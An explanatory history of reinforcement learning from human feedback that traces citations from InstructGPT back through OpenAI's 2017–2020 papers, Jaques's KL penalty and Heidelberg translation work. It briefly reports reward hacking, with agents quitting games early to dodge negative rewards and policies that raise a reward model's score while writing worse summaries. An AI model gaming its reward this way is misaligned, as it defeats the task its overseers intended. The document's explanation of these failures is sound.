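# Tracing the citation lineage of reinforcement learning from human feedback

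## What is RLHF, and what does it mean to trace its citations?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on human judgments of its behaviour. People compare things the system has done or written and choose the ones they prefer. A separate model learns to predict those choices, and the system is then trained to produce what the model predicts people will like. The method became famous in 2022, when *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues) described how OpenAI had used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year and said it had used the same methods.

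In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) illustrates the effect with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, trained only to predict the next word in a large body of text, names George W. Bush and then moves on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through RLHF and other further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. The difference isn't due to RLHF alone, because developers now run it as one stage of post-training, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

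### Why the reward has to be learned

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behavior to get more reward later. The rule it uses to choose actions is called its policy, which is now usually a neural network. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat. It measures the room temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater more or less at random. After much trial and error, it turns the heater on when the room is cold.

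Someone has to write that reward down, and for a thermostat one line is enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017; from here on "the 2017 paper") considers a harder case, a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward must be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear which function would measure how well an egg is scrambled. A rough substitute is risky because the policy will increase the reward by any available means, even if it does the task badly. This is known as reward hacking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists several cases of it and of related failures, including agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

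A person can recognise a good scrambled egg without being able to define one. RLHF uses this ability by having the person judge a small sample of a robot's behaviour. A reward model trained on those judgments then gives a numerical score to everything else, and the policy is trained to raise that score. Having the person score everything would take far too much of their time because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Demonstrating the task works only where a human can perform it, which may be impossible if the robot has many joints and a very non-human body.

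### The three steps

The standard method for language models is the one Ouyang and colleagues used. The policy is the language model, an "action" is a whole response to a prompt, and each response receives one score.

RLHF begins with demonstrations, in which hired writers answer a set of prompts the way the developers want them answered. The language model trains to imitate these answers. Next, labelers compare several of the model's responses to the same prompt and indicate which are better. A second network, the reward model, trains on their choices. It is usually a copy of the language model with the last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number instead of text. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm updates the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage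 uses no human labels, so any mistake in the reward model carries over to the language model. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the process.

The comparisons contain choices and no scores, so training the reward model requires a formula that connects the two. RLHF takes it from the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. Every item has a strength $p$ greater than zero, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Now write each strength as the exponential of a score, $p = e^{r}$, and divide top and bottom by $e^{r_1}$:

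$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

The symbol $\sigma$ stands for the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues note the similarity to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

Training then penalises the reward model according to how little probability it gave to the choice the person actually made. If the person preferred response 1, the penalty is

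$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

This is the pairwise logistic loss. Suppose the reward model scores two responses at 1.2 and 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts that a person will prefer the higher-scoring response with probability of about 0.69. If the person does, the loss is about 0.37. If the person prefers the other response, which the model gave a probability of about 0.31, the loss is about 1.17, and training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. The loss depends only on the gap, so scores of 6.2 and 5.4 would give the same loss. A reward model's score therefore has no natural zero and is meaningful only when compared with another score.

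During reinforcement learning, developers also subtract a KL penalty from the reward model's score. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it grows as the policy becomes more likely to produce responses that its starting model would rarely have given. Without it, the policy could drift towards text unlike anything in the comparison data, where the reward model's scores no longer reliably predict what people prefer.

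### Hops and citation roles

A paper's reference list shows some of where its ideas came from. A hop is one step from a paper to a work it cites. The InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues cites the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which cites Bradley and Terry's 1952 article, so the 1952 article is two hops behind InstructGPT. The InstructGPT paper doesn't cite Bradley and Terry directly, although its reward model is trained with a loss based on their article.

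A hop shows that a citation exists and leaves open what the citation is for. Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field*, had trained annotators label 1,969 citations in papers on natural language processing, giving each one of seven functions. The scheme has lasted: *Adapting Pretrained Language Models for Citation Classification via Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) has six of the seven in its instructions to a language model. For tracing a method, the seven reduce to three citation roles:

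- **Build on.** The authors use the earlier work, extend it or continue their own. Jurgens and colleagues' counts for these functions come to 438, or 22% of the total.
- **Contrast.** The authors set their work beside another to bring out a likeness or a difference (344 citations, 17%).
- **Mention.** The authors cite a work as background, as motivation or as something to try later. These make up the remaining 1,187, and 1,021 of them are plain background.

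The percentages are rough because the team searched for extra examples of some rare functions. The annotators also marked whether each citation was essential to understanding the new paper or merely positioned it in the literature, and this label is more useful here. They marked as essential 98% of the citations where the new paper used earlier work and none of the background citations.

The 2017 paper cites earlier work in all three roles within a page. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach as" two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues. They describe another group of papers, including one on a method called TAMER, as "less similar" in algorithmic approach. They open their discussion of related work with a bare list of ten papers. One of the Akrour papers is also in that list, so the same work is cited once as a mere mention and once as a foundation.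 A role therefore belongs to a particular sentence and can't be identified from the reference list alone.

Software can trace descent without anyone reading those sentences. The usual technique is main path analysis, which Price and Evans (2025), in *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, tested on more than twenty real networks. It treats a literature as a network of citation links ordered in time, and scores each link by how many chains pass through it from one end of the network to the other. If two chains lead up to a link and two lead on from it, the link scores four. The main path is the chain with the highest total. Price and Evans accept that nobody can prove such a path follows the route an innovation took, since the network leaves out social and institutional influences. They also found that a single path omits many works of similar importance. A simpler problem for tracing the ancestry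 of RLHF is that the count gives a passing mention the same weight as an acknowledged influence.

For a few dozen papers, reading is a better way to label the roles than automatic classification. Jurgens and colleagues' classifier scored only 0.59, where 1 is perfect. One of its difficult cases was a sentence describing the image database ImageNet, which looks like background until you read in the previous sentence that the new dataset was built to link to ImageNet.

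### The tracing rule

The rule, then, is to start from InstructGPT, follow the references that the authors say they build on, and do the same again at each paper this leads to. At every stop the trace asks for the source of five components separately:

- the comparison data;
- the loss;
- the reward model;
- query selection, meaning the choice of which pairs to show a person;
- the KL penalty.

A team can take its comparisons from one predecessor and its penalty from another, which a single line of parent papers would hide. This trace leaves out demonstrations because imitating examples is ordinary supervised learning and not specific to RLHF. The term "RLHF" doesn't help locate the method's origins, because Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to publications of 2021 and 2022, when the method was already several years old.

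Relying on authors' own statements about what influenced them means trusting those statements. *Measuring academic influence* (2015) makes the same choice, counting a reference as influential if the citing authors say it was. It also warns that a paper can shape people's work without their noticing, and that professional jealousy can stop them from admitting the influence.

It also matters which question the evidence is supposed to answer, because three different ones are easy to confuse.

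Who was first depends only on dates. Bradley and Terry published the preference formula in 1952, so their work came before its use in machine learning even if no one in that field had read it.

Who influenced whom depends on what people read, whom they worked with and what they carried from one project to the next. Being first isn't enough to establish influence. Kaufmann and colleagues credit two teams with independently introducing preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, and if that is right, neither team got the idea from the other.

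Of the three questions, only *Who is cited?* can be answered directly from a reference list, and a citation alone is weak evidence of influence. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) surveyed citing authors and found that 53.6% of references had at most a minor influence on their research.

Paul Christiano co-wrote the 2017 paper, the InstructGPT paper and both OpenAI papers that link them, so there is little doubt about influence among these papers. Before 2017 there is no such shared author, so the wording of the citations matters much more, and a backward search is most likely to go wrong. Historians of science use the word "precursorism" for the habit of finding forerunners of a modern idea among people who were working on something else. An old method's resemblance to RLHF may support a claim that it came first, but showing that it influenced RLHF requires a further link, such as an acknowledgement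 or a shared author.

The citation path runs from InstructGPT to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), then to the 2017 paper. It continues back to two papers by Akrour and colleagues (2012 and 2014) and one by Wilson and colleagues (2012), all in preference-based reinforcement learning, which learns behaviour from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. TAMER and learning to rank are also possible ancestors, but they are outside this path. TAMER is the best-known method of interactive shaping, in which a person trains an agent with live signals of approval and disapproval. Learning to rank is the branch of information retrieval that learns how to order search results.

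## What does InstructGPT cite as its source?

To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. Candidates first took a screening test, partly to check how well they could spot sensitive or harmful text. The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts and ranked model responses to about 33,000. Four fifths of the prompts used for rankings came from OpenAI's customers, who had typed them into an earlier InstructGPT model on the company's website.

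To collect comparisons faster, the team had each labeler rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Over 33,000 prompts that comes to somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The reward model trains on them with the pairwise logistic loss, averaged over all the pairs from one prompt:

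$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}})$$

The averaging keeps a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. The team also processed all the pairs from one prompt together. When they shuffled the pairs into one dataset, each response was used in as many as eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data.

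The paper is best known for finding that labelers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. The test prompts came from InstructGPT users, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results barely changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3.

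### Whom the authors credit

The InstructGPT paper discusses the method's origin mainly in three passages. It cites the 2017 paper and Stiennon and colleagues when it first names RLHF. At the start of the methods section, it states that its methodology "follows that of" Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues, who had applied it to continuing text in a given style and to summarising. The related-work section describes RLHF as "originally developed for training simple robots in simulated environments and Atari games", citing the 2017 paper and a 2018 follow-up on Atari games by Ibarz and colleagues.

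All of these except the follow-up are clearly "build on" citations. In the discussion, Ouyang and colleagues even describe the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers as part of "our broader research program". But the credit isn't of one kind. They name the 2017 paper as the origin of the technique, while for the details of how to do it they point to the two language-model papers, and mostly to the later one. This is easier to see with the five components separated:

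| Component | What the InstructGPT team did | Whom they credit for it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison data | Had labelers rank 4 to 9 responses per prompt | Nobody separately; the method as a whole follows Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues |
| Loss | Averaged the pairwise logistic loss over all pairs from a prompt | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Reward model | Turned a 6-billion-parameter language model into a scorer | Stiennon and colleagues |
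| Query selection | Sampled responses, mostly from the model trained on demonstrations | Nobody |
| KL penalty | Penalised each token for departing from the model trained on demonstrations | Nobody separately; the reinforcement learning stage follows Stiennon and colleagues |

The KL penalty shows how credit can be lost from one paper to the next. Stiennon and colleagues cite *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) as its source. Ouyang and colleagues use the same penalty but cite that work only as an example of human feedback in dialogue. Anyone who relied on the 2022 paper alone would miss that a component of the method came from Jaques and colleagues.

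### What is in the reference list, and what isn't

The oldest item in the InstructGPT reference list is a 2013 dataset of film-review sentences labelled for sentiment. The earliest RLHF work in the list is from 2017. The list doesn't include TAMER, Bradley and Terry's article, or anything from preference-based reinforcement learning or learning to rank.

Ouyang and colleagues also cite two older works from a different tradition, neither of which is about fitting a reward model to comparisons. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is a book about the dangers of AI systems far more capable than people. In "Corrigibility" (2015), Soares and colleagues ask how to build a system that doesn't resist being corrected or switched off. Ouyang and colleagues cite Bostrom when they admit that their approach doesn't directly address the problems of aligning superhuman systems, and again when they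 say that larger models will need more care. They cite "Corrigibility" as an example of the abstract, theoretical work that alignment research used to consist of, and contrast it with their own work with real customers.

The reference list is a better guide to why the InstructGPT team wanted the method than to where it came from. The team belonged to OpenAI's alignment group and wrote partly for readers with the same concerns. The missing older work is only weak evidence about the method's origins, because researchers commonly cite the latest version of a technique and rely on that version's references to cover its history. The 2017 paper, which InstructGPT cites, does cite Bradley and Terry, TAMER and preference-based reinforcement learning. Their absence in 2022 shows that the InstructGPT team didn't think it needed to mention them, but leaves open whether the method descends from them.

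### A list carried over from 2020

One sentence in the related-work section does appear to name a wider set of sources. After listing the papers that applied RLHF to summarising, Ouyang and colleagues describe them as "in turn influenced by" papers that used human feedback as a reward in other domains. They cite nine: three on dialogue, two on translation, and one each on semantic parsing (turning a sentence into a formal query), story generation, review generation and evidence extraction.

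Stiennon and colleagues had published the same list in 2020, with the same six domains and the same nine works in the same order. The order is neither alphabetical nor chronological, and even if the works stay grouped by domain, there are $6! \times 3! \times 2! = 8{,}640$ ways to arrange them, so it's hard to see how two people would arrive at the same one separately. Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Ryan Lowe and Paul Christiano co-wrote both papers, and they or their co-authors evidently reused the list and added a few newer works after it.

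The text around the list did change, in three ways that matter for the trace.

The first change is the verb. In 2020 the sentence said only that human feedback "has also been used as a reward" in other domains. InstructGPT changes this to "influenced by", which presents the same nine works as influences on the summarising papers. For at least one of the nine, the dates rule out at least part of that influence. The work on story generation appeared in February 2020, after Ziegler and colleagues had published one of those papers.

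InstructGPT also omits a sentence on learning to rank that appeared in Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 paper, and its reference list includes none of the five sources cited there. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their reward modelling approach "was developed in prior work on learning to rank", citing a textbook and four papers on search engines, the earliest from 1989.

InstructGPT also gives the 2017 paper a more central role than Stiennon and colleagues did in 2020. Their related-work section places it, with the Atari follow-up, in "a related line of research" on training agents in simulated environments. InstructGPT cites the same two papers as where RLHF was "originally developed". Both descriptions could be accurate if the first refers to the reward model and the second to the whole procedure. Still, the lineage looks much simpler when traced from the 2022 wording than from the 2020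 wording.

### Did the nine works use human feedback as a reward?

Three of the cited papers used human feedback. Jaques and colleagues extracted several reward functions from recorded conversations between people and chatbots, trained new chatbots on them, and tested those chatbots in live conversation. For translation, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, used feedback from eBay shoppers. The shoppers' five-star ratings were too unreliable to help, but indirect feedback, collected while people searched across languages, improved the translations. For semantic parsing, Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, logged people's judgments of one system's output and used them to train a better system.

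A fourth comes close. For Yi, Goel and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators*, annotators went through more than 15,000 conversations with chatbots and answered four yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it was interesting. A network learned to predict the answers. The team then used its scores to choose among 15 candidate responses, and also added them to the training loss of the chatbot. That is a reward model in all but name, learned from human judgments, but the chatbot's training involved no reinforcement learning. (Ouyang and colleagues cite this work a second time, among papers that fine-tune language models on many public datasets with written instructions. It doesn't do that, and the likeliest explanation is a slip with the reference.)

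The other five don't fit the description, each for a different reason.

The clearest case is *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (2016), in which Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues trained a translation system by reinforcement learning. A second network predicted how much each next word would add to the final BLEU score, an automatic measure of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. People had written the references, but nobody judged the system's output. Stiennon and colleagues cite the paper twice in one paragraph, once under human feedback and once, correctly, under reinforcement learning on BLEU. They must have known the paper, because one of them, Ryan Lowe, co-authored it.

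*Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation* (Cho, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used a method much like RLHF to generate reviews. It trained two scoring networks with a pairwise ranking loss and used their scores as rewards for a text generator. But the comparisons came from a program, not people. The program took hotel and restaurant reviews from TripAdvisor and Yelp, made bad versions by shuffling the sentences or attaching the wrong continuation, and labelled the original as better.

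The evidence-extraction entry also uses a model as the judge. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) trained agents to pick the sentences from a passage that would best convince a question-answering model of a given answer. They involved people only afterwards, to test whether the chosen sentences convinced them too. On one set of exam questions, people chose the best agent's answer 42% of the time after reading its sentence, compared with 25% when they saw no sentence.

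*Learning to Compare for Better Training and Evaluation* (Zhou and Xu, 2020) trains a model to say which of two texts is better, and human judgments made it noticeably more accurate. But Zhou and Xu labeled most of the training pairs automatically, by assuming that human writing beats machine writing and that a later version of a generator beats an earlier one. More importantly, they used the comparisons to choose training settings and to decide when to stop training, never as a reward. They point out that this improved the results without changing the training objective.

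The third dialogue paper, *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019), does use human feedback, but not as a reward. Its chatbot estimates how satisfied the user is. When the estimate is low, the chatbot asks the user what it should have said instead, and later trains on the reply as text to predict. Hancock and colleagues explicitly distinguish this from reinforcement learning, where the feedback is a number.

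None of this affects InstructGPT's results, and related-work lists often group papers loosely. The label "human feedback as a reward" would fit all nine works if it meant only "training or testing text generators on something other than imitation". But OpenAI's own researchers had made finer distinctions a year before the list appeared. In the introduction to the 2019 paper, Ziegler and colleagues cite five of the nine works and describe each accurately. They write that Cho and colleagues learned their models of coherence from existing text, that Yi and colleagues smoothed the rewards so that supervised learning would work, and that Hancock and colleagues continued supervised training. They list only Kreutzer and colleagues and Jaques and colleagues as having experimented with human evaluations as rewards. The 2020 list put all five works under one label and added four more, of which only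 the one by Lawrence and Riezler fits the label.

### What a carried-over list can show

The match between the two lists is good evidence that InstructGPT drew on the 2020 text, but poor evidence about the nine works themselves. Someone chose those works once, in 2020 or earlier, and repeating the list doesn't add an independent judgment of them. A program that counts citation chains would still find two routes from Cho and colleagues to InstructGPT, one direct and one through the 2020 paper, and would score the connection higher as a result.

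Read literally, "influenced by" would also require tracing all nine works, since the rule is to follow the references that authors say they build on. The 2020 reading, which treats them as mentions, is better because neither paper takes anything specific from eight of them. The exception is Jaques and colleagues, who belong in the ancestry because of the KL penalty, although the 2022 paper doesn't cite them for it.

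It is harder to tell why InstructGPT leaves out the sentence about learning to rank. It may have been cut to save space, because it meant little to readers interested in alignment, or because learning to rank no longer seemed the right ancestor. The sentence was the most direct statement in either paper about where the reward model came from, and a reader who starts from InstructGPT will find it only by going back to the 2020 paper.

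## Where did the language-model version get its parts?

InstructGPT cites the 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues, which takes most of its method from a paper Ziegler and colleagues published at OpenAI a year earlier. Stiennon and colleagues describe the two approaches as similar, and the papers share six authors. Together, the two papers moved RLHF from simulated robots and Atari games to language. The use of human comparisons came from the 2017 paper, and the KL penalty came from research on generating music. Other groups working on translation and summaries were learning rewards from human judgments at about the same time.

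### GPT-2 learns to copy

Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book, cheerfully in one and with vivid physical description in the other. In the other two tasks, it had to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and posts from Reddit, where people often end a long post with a short version marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read).

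Labelers saw four responses to each prompt and picked the best. The team followed the 2017 paper in asking people to choose, and offered four options so that labelers got more out of the time they spent reading the prompt. The loss compares the chosen response with all four:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{chosen}}}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}+e^{r_4}}$$

With two options this is the pairwise logistic loss.

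The team used comparisons partly because of the 2017 precedent and partly because it had tried ratings from 1 to 10 without success. Good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the model changed and they got used to its new output. When scores bunched at a few values, careless workers could also pass the quality checks with simple tricks.

The style tasks needed little data. After 5,000 choices, labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the untrained model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. They also preferred the cheerful model 77% of the time over one whose reward came from a program trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Collecting 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 made no clear difference.

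The summarization model was trained on 60,000 human choices. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news, but it had mostly learned to copy. It reproduced whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Ziegler and colleagues call such models "smart copiers" because they varied what they copied. The summary began with the post's first three words in 28% of all Reddit cases, but in only 0.2% of those where the post opened with a word like "hi" or "hello". Even so, labelers slightly preferred a baseline that copies the first three sentences to the model's summaries.

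An advantage of copying is that copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 of the copying model's were accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. The instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. That may explain why the model copied, but not why labelers preferred copied text to what people had written. The researchers suspect that some labelers looked for copying as a quick check on accuracy. When picking the best of four options, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the labelers between 38% and 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

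The team put much of the blame on collecting labels "online". Labelers judged the policy's latest responses during reinforcement learning, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. By the time anyone noticed a poor labeler, the reward model had already trained on some of that person's choices. The team planned to collect labels in batches in future and to freeze the reward model while the policy trained.

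### Batches and better labels

Stiennon and colleagues carried out that plan on Reddit posts, with 64,832 comparisons. They asked labelers to choose between two summaries instead of four, and supervised them far more closely. Before seeing the post, labelers wrote down how they understood each summary. They also recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale and could question the researchers in a shared chat room. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random guessing between two options would give 50% agreement, so these figures can't be compared directly with those from 2019.

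The team also started with a policy trained to imitate summaries written by Reddit users, rather than with a plain language model. Ziegler and colleagues had tried this too. Their combined model copied whole sentences much less often, but only 11 of its 30 Reddit summaries were accurate. The 2020 models were larger, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, and learned from better labels. InstructGPT kept the imitation stage and the batches, but again showed labelers more than two responses at a time.

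The main result is how often labelers preferred each model's summaries to the ones Reddit users had written. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human feedback, won 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. Some of this advantage is due to length, since the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowers their win rate by about five percentage points, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model still wins about 65% of the time. The reward model is also biased towards longer summaries. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

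Another experiment shows what the KL penalty is for. The team trained several policies against an early reward model, each with a different penalty strength. Policies that stayed fairly close to their starting point wrote better summaries. As the penalty weakened and the policies moved further away, the reward model predicted further improvement, but labelers liked the summaries less and less, until higher scores went with worse summaries.

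### The KL penalty came from melodies

Ziegler and colleagues write the reward that the policy actually receives as

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The policy being trained gives the response probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, the starting model gives it probability $\rho(y\mid x)$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence between the two models.

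Suppose a summary is 48 tokens long (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model writes) and training has doubled the probability of each token. The logarithm is then $48 \times \log 2 \approx 33.3$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, the penalty is about 1.66. The summary must therefore score 1.66 higher to break even with one whose probability hasn't changed. Under the reward model, that difference in score corresponds to about an 84% chance that people would prefer it.

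Ziegler and colleagues credit the penalty to two papers led by Natasha Jaques. In the earlier one, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, which appeared at a conference in 2017, started with a network that had learned from existing melodies to predict the next note. Its tunes wandered and repeated themselves. The team trained it further by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on rules of music theory. Such rules don't capture everything that makes a tune good, so the team kept a frozen copy of the original network and penalised the new one for departing from it. The new network was to maximise

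$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r(\tau)]/c \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(\tau)\,\|\,p(\tau)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a melody, $q$ the network in training, $p$ the frozen copy and $c$ a constant. Multiplying everything by $c$ gives the average reward minus $c$ times the KL divergence. Put $\beta$ for $c$ and a reward model for the music rules, and this is what the 2019 policy maximises.

The penalty has two parts, because minus the logarithm of $q/p$ equals $\log p - \log q$. The $\log p$ part rewards notes to which the original network gave high probability. Jaques and her co-authors tested a version with only this part and point out that it teaches the network to pick the single best note every time. The $-\log q$ part rewards variety. They also tried the method on molecules written as strings of characters, and more of the resulting strings described a possible molecule.

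None of this training used human feedback. *Sequence Tutor* cites work from 2007 to 2012 on KL control, a branch of control theory in which a controller pursues a goal but is penalised for departing from a default behaviour. Its new idea was to use a network already trained on data as the default. This component of RLHF therefore developed separately from the work on learning from people.

The later paper, from 2019, has the same equation with a chatbot in place of the composer. Jaques and colleagues trained the chatbot on a fixed set of recorded conversations, without trying out new replies on people. In this setting, reinforcement learning tends to overrate replies that the recordings barely cover. The penalty countered this by keeping the chatbot's replies close to those of its pretrained model. Jaques and colleagues argued that having people label good replies by hand doesn't scale, so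 they based the rewards on signals such as the user's mood and the length of the conversation. OpenAI's team adopted the penalty but collected tens of thousands of labels by hand.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for partly the same reasons. They wanted variety, and they wanted to keep the policy where the reward model's scores were still valid, which is close to the chatbot problem. In the style tasks, labelers judged only the style, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. In a trial without the penalty, where a program scored cheerfulness, the model wrote things like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Once, while the authors were asleep, a bug reversed the reward but still kept the model close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, in fluent English.

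Jaques and her co-authors used variants of Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible next step. OpenAI replaced Q-learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly in small steps.

Ziegler and colleagues credit both of Jaques's papers as the source of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues credit only the later one, and cite the earlier one, *Sequence Tutor*, as an example of reinforcement learning on automatic measures. InstructGPT later gives no source for the penalty.

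### Translators that learn from ratings

Language-processing researchers were using reinforcement learning before OpenAI's team did. Translation and summarising systems learned by imitating human examples, but researchers scored the finished systems with BLEU or ROUGE, a similar measure for summaries. MIXER, a 2015 method by Ranzato and colleagues, addressed this mismatch by using the measure as the reward. It started with imitation and gradually introduced reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues cite it first in their account of this literature.

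Stefan Riezler's group at Heidelberg University wanted to replace the measure with feedback from a user. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) trained a translation system on a single score for each translation it produced. "Bandit" refers to slot machines, where a player sees what one lever pays but not what the others would have paid. But the researchers simulated the user by using BLEU to score each translation against a reference translation that the system never saw.

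Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) extended this to neural networks in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*. One of their variants learned from judgments of which of two translations was better. They posted it in April 2017, about two months before the 2017 paper, so they can't have got the idea of learning from pairs from that paper. The preferences were again simulated, and the method had no reward model. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018) point out in *APRIL* that such methods use each preference for one update and then discard it. They could need hundreds of thousands of answers, even from a simulated user who never made a mistake.

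Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, at the University of Maryland, asked whether such learning would still work with ratings as flawed as real people's in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017). They distorted BLEU scores by rounding them to a few levels, adding random noise and making the simulated rater too harsh or too kind. They matched the noise to human ratings of 7,200 translations. Noise at the human level cut the improvement by about 30%, while rounding to six levels did no harm. The abstract, from July 2017, already contains the phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback", but as a description rather than the name of a method. Its reference list omits the 2017 paper, which was then about a month old.

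Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) brought human ratings into this line of work with *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. They had 16 students rate 800 translations on a five-point scale and 14 students compare the same translations in pairs. They trained one reward model to predict the ratings and another to predict the comparisons, then used each to train a translation system. The ratings raised BLEU from 27.0 to 28.1, and the comparisons raised it to 27.8.

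These gains are small, and they don't come from the 800 translations alone. To keep the reward models from memorising such a small dataset, the team mixed in 90,000 translations with automatic scores. The reward models were also inaccurate, with rank correlations of about −0.22 and −0.13 with a measure of translation error, where −1 would be perfect. Still, the procedure has the main stages of RLHF. It also guards against the danger that the KL penalty addresses, by sampling cautiously so that the system rarely wrote sentences unlike those the reward model had learned from.

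The Heidelberg group had worked on learning from feedback before Christiano et al. (2017), but it took its pairwise reward model from that paper. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler introduce their formula with the words "Following Christiano et al. (2017)". They also cite the paper beside TAMER as work that learns a reward function from people and then trains on it. They distinguish their own work by its setting, in which people judge a fixed collection of translations in advance instead of interacting with a system as it learns.

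Their finding that ratings work better than comparisons seems to contradict OpenAI's experience, but the conditions were different. The Heidelberg team corrected for each rater's habits, and its translations didn't change while people were rating them, so the drift that troubled OpenAI couldn't occur. The raters agreed with each other about equally well in both formats, and there were too few of them for the study to be conclusive. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) later objected that nobody had evaluated the reliability of the preferences in the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers. That is too strong, since both OpenAI language papers report how often labelers agreed, though neither reports a controlled comparison with ratings. The same sentence wrongly cites the 2017 paper as work on summarising.

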